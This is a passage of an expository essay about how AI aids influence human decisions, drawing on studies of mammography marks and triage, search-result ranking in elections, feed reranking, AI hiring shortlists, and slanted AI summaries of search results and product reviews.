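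Even above the break-even point, the marks make the reader worse at finding the cancers the software misses. Suppose the software marks 8 of 10 cancers, and the unaided reader is equally good at finding the marked and unmarked ones. With the marks, the reader finds 7.2 of the 8 instead of 5.6, but only 0.8 of the other two instead of 1.4. The total rises by one cancer, from 7 to 8.

This matters more if the unmarked cancers are concentrated in one group of women, such as those with dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour on an X-ray. The table below applies the same detection rates to 1,000 cancers and assumes the software marks 90% of cancers in ordinary tissue but only 40% in dense tissue.

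| Breast tissue | Cancers | Marked by the software | Found unaided | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 720 | 560 | 680 |
| Dense | 200 | 80 | 140 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 800 |

With the software, readers find 100 more cancers overall but 20 fewer among women with dense tissue, because it marks less than the break-even 60% of that group's cancers. A hospital that checked only the total would report a success. To discover the loss, it would have to count missed cancers separately for each group, and it might not know in advance which groups to compare.

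The example also leaves out healthy women, for whom a mark can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Fenton and colleagues examined this in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), which covered about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities. At the seven facilities that adopted the software, the share of healthy women correctly given a negative result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers radiologists found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that increase.

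Lehman and colleagues also found no benefit from the software after digital images had replaced film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, detection was lower with the software. The study was observational, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, but the results give no reason to assume that extra marks are harmless.

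### AI marks and the number of readers

Those results concern older software, which produced many false marks. Radiologists had good reason to dismiss most marks, but they also dismissed some that pointed to real cancers. Modern AI systems learn from large collections of mammograms and are much more accurate, so they are more likely to be above the break-even point. Recent studies have found that AI support can increase cancer detection.

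*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), the largest of these studies, covered 12 screening sites in Germany and some 463,000 women aged 50 to 69. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference of at least three decides whether to recall the woman. The AI labelled scans "normal" if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It also raised an alert if a radiologist judged a scan normal after the AI had rated it highly suspicious.

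Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women. The AI's alerts led to 204 of the diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so the study was not randomised. They might have used it more for certain kinds of scan, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

The alert came after the radiologist had reached a judgement, so it could only prompt a second look, but the "normal" label was visible from the start and could encourage a quicker reading, much as a missing mark can. The higher detection rate is for the alert and the label together, and doesn't show whether radiologists missed more of the cancers that carried a "normal" label.

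A Swedish randomised trial let AI influence how many radiologists read each mammogram. Sweden normally uses two. For one group of women, AI gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest generally went to one. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among about 106,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.0 with standard double reading. The AI group required 44% fewer readings, and its false-positive rate was only slightly higher, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

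Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused illness, so higher detection alone doesn't prove that fewer women were harmed by a missed cancer. A better check is the number of interval cancers, which women discover between screenings. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that AI triage greatly increased missed cancers overall.

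These results strongly favour AI and come from clinical practice. They also show how much an information system can determine without recommending a treatment or a recall. Radiologists in the Swedish trial kept formal authority over every recall, but the score determined whether one or two of them would read a woman's scan before any had formed an opinion. If a single reader misses a cancer in a low-scoring scan, nobody knows whether a second would have found it. The trial's averages can't rule out worse results for a small group of women whose cancers the AI tends to score low.

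### Reading first and seeing the marks afterwards

One remedy is to hide the marks until the radiologist has finished an unaided reading. The American regulator required this order when it first approved computer-aided detection. In the earlier example, the software marks 8 of 10 cancers. Reading unaided, the radiologist finds 5.6 of those 8 and 1.4 of the other 2, for a total of 7. If the marks then raise the 5.6 to 7.2 and the radiologist keeps every earlier finding, the total rises to 8.6, compared with 8.0 when the marks are visible from the start, and detection of unmarked cancers does not fall.

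The 8.6 figure holds only if radiologists search just as carefully when they know the marks will come later. Skitka's students relied on alerts they had not yet received, and a tired radiologist could do the same. The remedy also loses most of the time the software would save, because the radiologist has to search the whole image before seeing the marks. Clinics that buy AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists may find that hard to accept.

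Screening programmes can make it harder for radiologists to consult the AI before reading a scan by giving the AI a separate role. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If either found something suspicious, the case went to a consensus meeting. The AI added every scan that received its highest risk score, and the radiologists could see its results at the meeting. A low score could not remove a case from the meeting, but it could still influence the discussion of a scan that a radiologist had flagged. A stricter rule would forbid the meeting to dismiss a suspicious finding merely because the AI had not flagged it.

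This arrangement keeps the two human readers independent of each other, which Skitka's paired students were not. If both radiologists see the same marks from the start, they are likely to neglect the same unmarked areas, and the second reading adds less than it appears to. However, two people still have to read every scan, and the consensus meeting gets more cases. AI triage saves work by removing a reader, so it can't also preserve two independent readings.

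Training might help if it shows readers where the software fails. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) was a British study with 22 readers, only one of whom had used AI before. They watched a ten-minute video and went through 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer and, if so, where. Readers can learn from such cases which kinds of tumour the software overlooks, which is more specific than the general warnings that did not reduce missed events among Skitka's students. But 100 cases may contain few of the rarer cancers, and readers would need new examples whenever the supplier changed the software.

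## Ranked search results before elections and shortlists in hiring

Unlike a mark on a mammogram, a ranked list can take options out of view. People tend to favour whatever is near the top, even when they are free to read the whole list (the *position effect*), and they cannot choose an option the list leaves out (*exclusion*). Voters who look up candidates on a search engine mainly face the position effect, because lower results are only a click or two away. When a manager receives 10 names out of 200 applicants, the other 190 are excluded, and the order of the 10 may also influence her.

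Trusting the order of search results is usually sensible. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a study by the psychologist Robert Epstein's group, attributes this trust to the questions people normally ask. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the right answer is nearly always at the top. People learn to trust high-ranked results, and they keep trusting them when they ask which guitar brand is best or whom to vote for.

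### Thirty web pages in opposite orders

Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on this habit in 2015, in a paper that Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate. They built a mock search engine that returned 30 real results about an election. In the American experiments, every participant could open the same 30 pages, and only their order differed. One group saw the pages favouring one candidate at the top and those favouring the rival at the bottom, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

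Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes searching and then voted again. In the first four experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be Australian prime minister in 2010. The researchers picked a foreign election so that participants would have no settled opinion. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election, with undecided voters who knew the three candidates well.

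The main measure, "vote manipulation power" (VMP), is the percentage increase in the number of people who vote for the candidate their ranking favours. If x people in the biased groups support the favoured candidate before the search and x′ do so afterwards, VMP is (x′ − x)/x.

| Experiment | Participants | VMP | Showed no awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, open bias | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
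| San Diego, light disguise | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

The researchers disguised the bias by moving a single result favouring the other candidate up to fourth or third place on the first page. They counted participants as aware of the bias only if those participants said that something about the results had bothered them and then described bias in their own words. Some participants probably noticed and said nothing.

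The online experiment shows the effect most clearly. Before the search, about 45% of each group shown a biased ranking preferred Gillard. Afterwards, 69.9% of the people whose ranking favoured her voted for her, compared with 32.6% of those whose ranking favoured Abbott and 53.9% of the control group. Reversing the order of the same 30 pages therefore changed her share by 37 percentage points. By the test described earlier, whoever set the order had a great deal of effective authority, even though all the participants cast their own votes and could have read every page.

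Participants in San Diego spent most of their time on the first page of search results, and users of real search engines behave similarly. In February 2017, 62.3% of clicks went to the first three results.

### How many votes a ranking moves

VMP makes the effect look larger than it is. Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that it adds up shifts towards rival candidates, whereas a real manipulator would favour only one. With three candidates, it can exceed 100%. In her example, there are three groups of 600 people, with 200 in each group supporting each candidate. If support for each group's favoured candidate rises from 200 to 420, VMP is 660/600, or 110%, although only 220 people in each group changed their vote.

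The Indian result shrinks most on closer inspection. After searching, 77 more people supported the favoured candidates than before, which is 10.6% of the 728 who already supported them but only 3.6% of all participants. Zweig puts the shift at between 2% and 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. The experiment also had no neutral ranking, so part of the change may have come simply from reading about the candidates.

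The groups shown different biased rankings can still be compared with each other. Narendra Modi's share rose by 4.2 points among people whose ranking favoured him and fell by about 2.4 among people whose ranking favoured a rival. Across the three candidates, the gap between these two changes was between 4 and 7 points. That is far less than the 37 points in the American experiment, but it would be enough to decide a close election if most voters saw the same ranking.

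The paper's most quoted claims are that biased rankings can shift undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some groups. Zweig traces the 20% to the Indian experiment, where leaving out the 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate raises VMP to 19.8%. This removes cases where the manipulation failed while keeping those where it succeeded. The often-cited 80% is the result for moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. The researchers examined many subgroups, and the most extreme result among many small groups will often be large by chance.

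The paper calculates the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn by multiplying the share of voters with internet access by the share of those voters who are undecided and then by VMP. Zweig also rejects this formula, but it works for two candidates if the undecided voters start out evenly split. Suppose 80% of voters are online and 10% of them are undecided. Then 8% of the electorate is open to influence, with 4% leaning each way. If the ranking increases one side's 4% by a quarter (a VMP of 25%), 1% of the electorate changes sides and the margin changes by 2 points, the same result as the formula (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25).

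The number that goes into the formula is the weaker part. An increase of a quarter is modest for Americans reading about Australian politicians, but more than double what the researchers found in India. Familiarity with the candidates probably explains much of the difference. Even within the American online experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among people who said they knew them well. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* also objects that some voters never use a search engine to learn about candidates, and that the effect may not be equally strong for all undecided voters who do.

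All five experiments also measured votes right after a single search, so nobody knows how much of the shift would have survived a week of campaigning and conversation. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper, reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can produce larger and larger shifts. This answers part of the objection, but real voters also see opposing views between searches.

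### Warnings and balanced orders

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people, using the 2015 British election. Without a warning, vote manipulation power (VMP) was 39.0%, very close to the earlier result. A warning banner that named the candidate favoured by the ranking reduced VMP to 22.1%. Adding a label beside each result to show which candidate it favoured lowered VMP to 13.8%, and people read more of the lower results. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect completely.

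Noticing the bias did not protect people who saw no warning. VMP was 67.9% among those who noticed it and 36.8% among those who did not. Epstein and Robertson had suggested after their first experiments that people trust the ranking so much that they take an obvious bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. Another possible explanation is that the people who read most closely were more likely both to notice the bias and to find the pages persuasive. Among people shown the simple banner, those who noticed the bias shifted slightly less than those who did not.

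These warnings worked better than the "Verify" prompts in Skitka's flight simulation, probably because they told people which way the results were biased. Such a warning requires someone to identify the bias first. Here, independent raters had scored every page in advance, but a company that skewed its results on purpose would not show a warning voluntarily. Epstein and colleagues therefore proposed a browser extension that would detect bias without the search engine's cooperation.

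Alternating results between opposing sides avoids the need for a warning, but it suits elections better than questions of fact. If one side of a dispute about vaccines is wrong, giving it every other result would pull readers away from the answer they would reach with all the evidence and enough time.

Position effects also occur outside elections. Epstein and Li (2024) used the same method in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinion on the topic they searched. The number of people who held the favoured view rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for the origins of sexual orientation. In the AI experiment, which did not disguise the bias, 38.2% of people noticed it. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which is mainly about answers placed above search results, included 208 people who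 saw only a biased ranking, and their VMP was 44.1%. Epstein co-wrote all of these replications, so they are stronger evidence that the result is repeatable in his group's set-up than that it holds elsewhere.

### Reordered social-media feeds

A social-media feed is also a ranked list, but few people open it with a question in mind. Experiments on feeds avoid some weaknesses of the search studies, because people use their own accounts for days or months and already have political opinions. The effects they find are much smaller and less consistent than those in the search studies.

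Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, while other users kept the normal feed, which an algorithm ranks. The researchers reported in *Science* in 2023 that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, hostility to the other party and political knowledge did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place during part of the experiment, so the algorithmic feed used for comparison was not entirely typical.

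Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in 2025 when they made a more targeted change to people's feeds on X. Without the company's help, they used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of about 1,250 users for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved those posts up or down. Moving them down made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made them feel about two points colder.

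Gauthier and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) ran a seven-week experiment with almost 5,000 American users of X. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues, but switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not move people back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off.

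This asymmetry may explain part of the null result from 2023. Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years, and whose lists of friends and followed accounts already reflected it, so their result does not show that introducing the algorithm had no effect. The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed alters many kinds of content at once, and the effects may cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post and measured the feeling it was most likely to affect. The platforms and years differed too. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in hostility between the parties, so the two studies that found effects found different ones.

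A two-point change in feeling and a 37-point change in votes are on different scales, but the gap may partly reflect how much people already knew. An American who spends five minutes reading about Tony Abbott may learn nearly everything she will ever know about him from the top of one list, whereas a feed adds a little each day to opinions people have held for years.

### An applicant's path through AI ranking

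A job applicant ranked below the cut-off cannot make a recruiter look further down the list, whereas a voter can open the second page of search results. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) traced how an AI tool would fit into hiring at a large municipality. They used documents, a demonstration and interviews from before the municipality had put the tool into use, so their model shows where the tool could influence a decision but not how many good applicants it would reject. Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the paid assessment.

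Suppose a woman applies for a job in elderly care. A chat program asks her questions and records her answers without judging them. A separate scoring module translates each answer, which removes some differences in spelling and grammar, and scores it. The software then adds up the scores, giving some questions more weight. Sometimes outside human assessors score the interview as a whole instead. The recruiter receives a ranked list of applicants.

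Whoever sets the weights can change which applicant ranks first, even if the applicants' scores stay the same. One applicant might score 9 for experience and 5 for communication, while another scores 6 and 9. If experience counts for 60% of the total, the first applicant leads by 7.4 to 7.2. If the two qualities count equally, the second leads by 7.5 to 7.0.

The software scores each answer separately, so a clumsy answer to one question cannot affect the score for the next. The supplier's tests found no bias by gender or ethnicity in the most commonly used scoring models. Recruiters can open the list and inspect individual answers, but they can't see whether a score came from software or from a person, and they can't change it. With hundreds of applicants, disputing the order takes hours longer than accepting it.

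The tool's effect on the woman depends on where in the hiring process the municipality uses it. In the most cautious arrangement, the tool only screens out people who fall short of the requirements, and may keep borderline applicants with strong scores. The municipality then discards the scores, and recruiters judge the remaining applicants from recorded video interviews. In the second, recruiters see the AI's score next to their own assessment, with no rule for reconciling the two. In the third, the AI replaces the video interview and draws up the shortlist, so no recruiter considers the woman unless she is on it.

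In all three cases, the supplier describes the tool as support for recruiters, who make the decisions. Brännström and colleagues argue that the supplier still bears some responsibility when its tool provides the information recruiters use to decide. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk but exempts some systems that perform only preparatory tasks.

The woman may want to know why she was rejected. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, point out that her question concerns the whole process, including the criteria and the competition, not just the algorithm. If she came eleventh for a shortlist of ten, her score alone can't explain the rejection. She would also need to know why the list stopped at ten and how close her score was to the tenth applicant's.

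Shortlists also exclude people when no AI is involved. At Barcelona's public employment agency, a human analyst turns an employer's wishes into filters and keywords, reviews the profiles the database returns and draws up a shortlist. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the agency, the analyst follows no formal protocol and records no reasons for leaving people out. The agency doesn't systematically track what happens after it sends the shortlist. An AI ranking at least applies the same rule to everyone and can leave a record, so it could be easier to examine than the process it replaces.

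### Choosing people after an AI recommendation

Experiments on hiring show that people may adopt an AI's preferences as well as its ranking. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people who worked without AI selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. They could see all the candidates and were free to disagree with the AI, so the effect did not depend on the AI excluding anyone.

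Recruiters at work may behave better than that. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The portal shows recruiters a list of AI recommendations, which they can check or skip before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. The researchers compared how often qualified women and qualified men appeared on the resulting lists. The AI's lists were the least fair by gender, and recruiters searching alone did better. The fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates.

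Several differences could explain the contrast with Wilson's experiment. The Danish recruiters could add people the AI had missed, and Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. The recruiters also chose whether to look at the recommendations for each vacancy, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed. The vacancies in the two groups therefore differed, and part of the improvement may reflect the kind of job. Jobindex also does not know whom the employers hired, so a fair list of contacted candidates may still have led to unfair hiring.

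Better recommendations can also make recruiters less careful, a risk similar to the one pilots face with a reliable aid. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

Ignoring the AI can also lead to worse shortlists, because recruiters' own information is often poor. *Better Together* (2025) examined a hiring process in which a randomised experiment varied whether recruiters saw a report on an AI-led interview when they drew up shortlists. Adding the AI's ratings improved predictions of which candidates were strong, especially for junior jobs, where CVs are least informative. The ratings raised the AUC by 0.18 for junior candidates and 0.08 for the rest. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen strong candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen weak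 one, so guessing would give 0.5.

### Measuring the narrowing in bits

One way to compare how much an AI and a person contribute to a decision is to measure how far each narrows the options. Each halving of the options counts as one bit. Suppose a manager has to fill one post from 200 applicants, and an AI gives her a shortlist of 10. Going from 200 applicants to 1 takes log₂(200), or 7.6 bits. The AI contributes log₂(200/10), or 4.3 bits, and the manager contributes log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. By this measure, the AI does more than half of the narrowing, although the manager makes the appointment.

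The count can change depending on where the rules came from. Suppose 160 of the applicants lack a licence that the law requires. Removing them leaves 40 and takes 2.3 bits, but any honest recruiter would have done the same. The AI's judgement then accounts only for the step from 40 applicants to 10, which takes 2 bits, less than the manager's 3.3.

The manager's choice may also carry less than the full 3.3 bits. If she picks the top name 70% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, someone who knows the ranking has only about 1.8 bits of uncertainty left about her choice. That figure would be the same whether she favoured the top name because of its position or because the ranking was good and she agreed with it.

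The measure's largest omission is how suitable the applicants are. A shortlist drawn by lottery also supplies 4.3 bits, as does one that contains the ten worst applicants. The manager loses nothing if the 190 excluded people were all unsuitable, but she can no longer hire the person she would have chosen after reading every application if that person was among them. The measure also ignores how much the ten differ from each other. Choosing among ten nearly identical applicants gives the manager little influence over what kind of person gets the job, yet it counts for the same 3.3 bits as choosing among ten very different ones.

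### Looking below the cut-off

An employer can check whether a shortlist leaves out good applicants by reading some of the applications it excludes. In the example, the manager could read 10 of the 190 excluded applications at random. If 19 of the 190 deserved a place, she would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If only 2 did, the chance would be about one in ten. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a particular applicant who was wrongly excluded, but it can reveal a bad filter, especially if the employer pools samples from many vacancies. The reviewers should read the rejected applications mixed in with shortlisted ones and without the AI's scores, or they may repeat its judgement. Hiring records can't replace this check, because an employer never learns how well the people it turned away would have done the job.

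Showing several rankings addresses a different problem, which is that the order depends on how the software weights each quality. Two lists with different weights would have shown the manager that the applicants with 7.4 and 7.2 points change places when communication counts for more. She would then have to decide which quality matters, instead of accepting the choice of whoever configured the software. The success of alternating search results suggests that varying the order could also weaken position effects in hiring, though those experiments studied voters. But several rankings based on the same chat interview will all miss whatever the interview missed, and someone still has to choose which rankings to show.

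A more modest remedy is to stop ranking candidates who are too close to separate. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends that software instead show a tie, request another fact or decline to recommend. It also advises designers to keep firm requirements, such as permission to work, separate from the score, and to show where each requirement came from and who may override it. A manager could then see how the law, her own instructions and the software each narrowed the list.

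The Danish results suggest letting recruiters run their own searches after they have seen the AI's list. The remedy for radiologists uses the opposite order, in which they read the scan before seeing the AI's output. A radiologist can examine a whole image unaided, but no recruiter can read 180,000 CVs, and seeing a list first may help her work out what to search for. It is hard to tell from the gender balance of the lists whether this also narrows her idea of a good candidate. An employer could test this by randomly assigning vacancies either to recruiters who search first or to recruiters who see the recommendations first.

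## AI summaries in search results and product reviews

A ranked list changes the order of search results but leaves each page's wording intact, whereas an AI summary omits, reorders and rewords the material. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) shows a customer's review of a Samsung tablet beside a summary by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The customer alternates between praise and complaints, calling the tablet "very light and attractive" and sometimes "super fast", but decides to return it because it has too little storage. The summary leaves out the tablet's speed and looks, fits all its praise into half a sentence and follows it with a string of complaints. It also describes connection problems that the customer had "from time to time" simply as "connection issues".

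These changes are hard for a reader to detect, though none is clearly wrong and a summary that kept everything would be useless. A voter can scroll down a list of results, and a radiologist can look at the unmarked part of a scan, but a shopper can only find out what a summary left out by reading the original reviews, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

### One-sided summaries of the same search results

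In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had the same 12 results, shown in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or middle of the page. The researchers told GPT-4o to write each summary from the results' headlines and snippets and to emphasise only benefits or only harms.

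The summaries contained only information that also appeared in the results below them, so the display changed while the facts stayed the same, as the test of effective authority requires. Participants then rated on six-point scales how good, beneficial and wise the practice was (their attitude), how likely they were to take it up (their intention) and how strongly they supported a related policy.

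| Comparison | Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or none | Attitude | +0.375 (0.25) | −0.398 (0.27) |
| Summary or none | Intention | +0.146 (0.09), not significant | −0.347 (0.21) |
| Summary or none | Policy support | +0.063 (0.04), not significant | −0.340 (0.23) |
| Top or middle of page | Attitude | +0.145 (0.10), not significant | −0.255 (0.17) |
| Top or middle of page | Intention | +0.123 (0.08), not significant | −0.172 (0.11), not significant |
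| Top or middle of page | Policy support | −0.025 (0.02), not significant | −0.102 (0.07), not significant |

The policy questions were about restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. Xu and colleagues report that answers moved towards the summary, so a lower policy score presumably means more support for restrictions.

The numbers in brackets are effect sizes in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers. An effect of 0.25 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the benefit summary would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who saw none about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. Replacing a benefit summary with a harm summary made a larger difference, moving the average attitude by 0.77 points, or about 15% of the length of the scale.

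Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries influenced attitudes, intentions and policy support. Their main test found significant effects on all three, but it combined the benefit and harm summaries. On their own, the benefit summaries significantly changed only attitudes. When the researchers directly compared the strength of the two kinds of summary, they found no significant difference for any outcome, so the study does not show that warnings persuade people more than praise does.

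Whether a summary appeared mattered more than where it appeared. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top significantly strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly because of the harm summaries, but did not significantly strengthen its effect on intentions or policy support. Moving summaries down the page would therefore probably remove only part of their influence.

People who knew less about a topic were swayed more by the benefit summaries. Each extra point on a six-point familiarity scale reduced the effect on attitudes by about 0.19, half the average effect. There was no such pattern for the harm summaries. People with more general trust in AI responded more strongly to benefit summaries in their attitudes and intentions, and to harm summaries in their intentions and policy views. However, participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the page may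 have affected those ratings.

Because no participant saw a balanced summary, the experiment can't separate the effect of having a summary from the effect of having a slanted one. A balanced summary might not have changed attitudes. Participants also couldn't click on the results or choose what to search for, and the median participant finished the study in under five minutes. Someone deciding whether to give a child raw milk might read further, or might read only the summary at the top of the page.

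### Product reviews that contradict the summary

Amazon began testing AI summaries of customer reviews in 2023 and now puts them on product pages under the words "Customers say". In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to compare their influence with that of the reviews themselves. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a pack of garbage bags.

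For each product, participants first saw the seller's description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each step they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their ratings. Half the summaries and half the sets of reviews were positive. To make opposite summaries of the same product, the researchers edited Amazon's text by hand, so that a camera with fast autofocus in one version had slow autofocus in the other.

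Participants' attitudes moved towards the summary by an average of 0.64 points, and their intentions to buy by 0.61. The size of the shift depended heavily on the summary's tone and on when participants saw it. The attitude figures below come from the coefficients of the researchers' model, for a product with an average earlier rating.

| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
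| Summary after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

A negative summary that came first moved people's ratings by almost a point and a half on a scale from one to five. Part of the difference in effect between negative and positive summaries may come from the scale, because someone who gives a product four out of five after reading the seller's description can go up by only one point but down by three.

The reviews changed people's attitudes about equally whether people read them before or after the summary. Wang and colleagues describe the result as anchoring, the tendency to hold on to a judgement formed from the first information received. They found that either source could form that first judgement, but only the reviews could change one already formed. The reviews' average effect on attitudes was 0.67 points larger when the two sources disagreed than when they agreed, while the summary's was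 0.08 points larger. When the sources disagreed, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after the summary, compared with 23% after the reviews.

This is evidence of anchoring by reviews more than by summaries. People who read the reviews first paid little attention to a later summary, but people who read the summary first still changed their minds after reading the reviews. A summary read first therefore has a lasting influence mainly on shoppers who stop there, as many probably do. Wang and colleagues note that, according to a 2025 Pew Research Center report, Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared.

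It is also unclear why the reviews were so persuasive. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI", which suggests that the human source mattered. But the reviews were also longer and more vivid than the summary. In one, a photographer wrote that her camera's shutter jammed during a paid session and she had to refund her client. The summary said only that customers found the camera unreliable. The experiment did not include a human-written summary or AI-written reviews, so it can't show whether participants distrusted AI or found stories more convincing than generalities.

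The summaries were more extreme than typical Amazon summaries, which mix praise with complaints. Repeating a question after participants had read new information may also have enlarged the effects, because they may have felt that the researchers expected a different answer.

### Influence that people underestimate

After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the description, the AI summary and the reviews by helpfulness. Participants put the reviews first by a wide margin. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had moved their ratings further than the reviews had in roughly 27% to 28%.

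Participants underrated the summary's influence more often than they overrated it. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had influenced them more. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5%. In the remaining two-thirds, they ranked the more influential source higher. These percentages do not quite fit with the 15.6%, perhaps because of how the researchers counted ties, so the exact size of the underestimate is uncertain.

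Helpfulness rankings are also an imperfect measure of whether people know what influenced them. A shopper may say that reviews helped her most because they confirmed a view she knows she formed from the summary. The researchers did not ask people directly which source had changed their minds, and they had not planned this analysis in advance. People also had some insight into their own judgements, since they tended to rank a source as more helpful when it had moved them further, though the correlation was modest.

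If the finding holds, labels and disclaimers meant to reduce people's trust in AI may have limited effect, because these participants already said they preferred human reviews and the summaries still influenced them. In Xu's experiment, some of the summaries had less effect on people with little trust in AI, so scepticism probably gives partial protection. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers could show users afterwards which source had changed their ratings. That is feasible in an experiment that collects a rating at every step, but a shop doesn't know what its customers thought before they read the summary.

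### How often models change the tone

Xu's and Wang's experiments used summaries that researchers had deliberately slanted, so they can't show how often AI models slant a summary without being asked. Alessa and colleagues tried to measure this with four models, 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 interviews from American news broadcasters.

They used GPT-4o-mini to label every original text and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the original:

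framing-change rate = (summaries with a different label) / (all summaries).

To measure primacy, which here means extra emphasis on the beginning of a text, they divided each original into three equal parts. Software converted the parts and the summary into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and then calculated how similar each part was to the summary, with 1 as the maximum. A summary counted as biased towards the beginning if

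similarity to the first part > similarity to the middle part + 0.05.

The average framing-change rate was 21.86%, and the average primacy rate was 5.94%. Each is an unweighted average of eight results, for four models on two kinds of text. All four models were small or old even when the paper came out. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, and the averages rose to 26.42% and 10.12%. Alessa and colleagues gave separate results for the two added models in a reply to reviewers.

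| Model | Framing change, product reviews | Framing change, interviews | Primacy, product reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

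The newer models did worse on most of these measures, which is evidence against the idea that the problem will disappear as models improve. But both are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so their rates are not a reliable guide to the summaries that search engines and shops show today.

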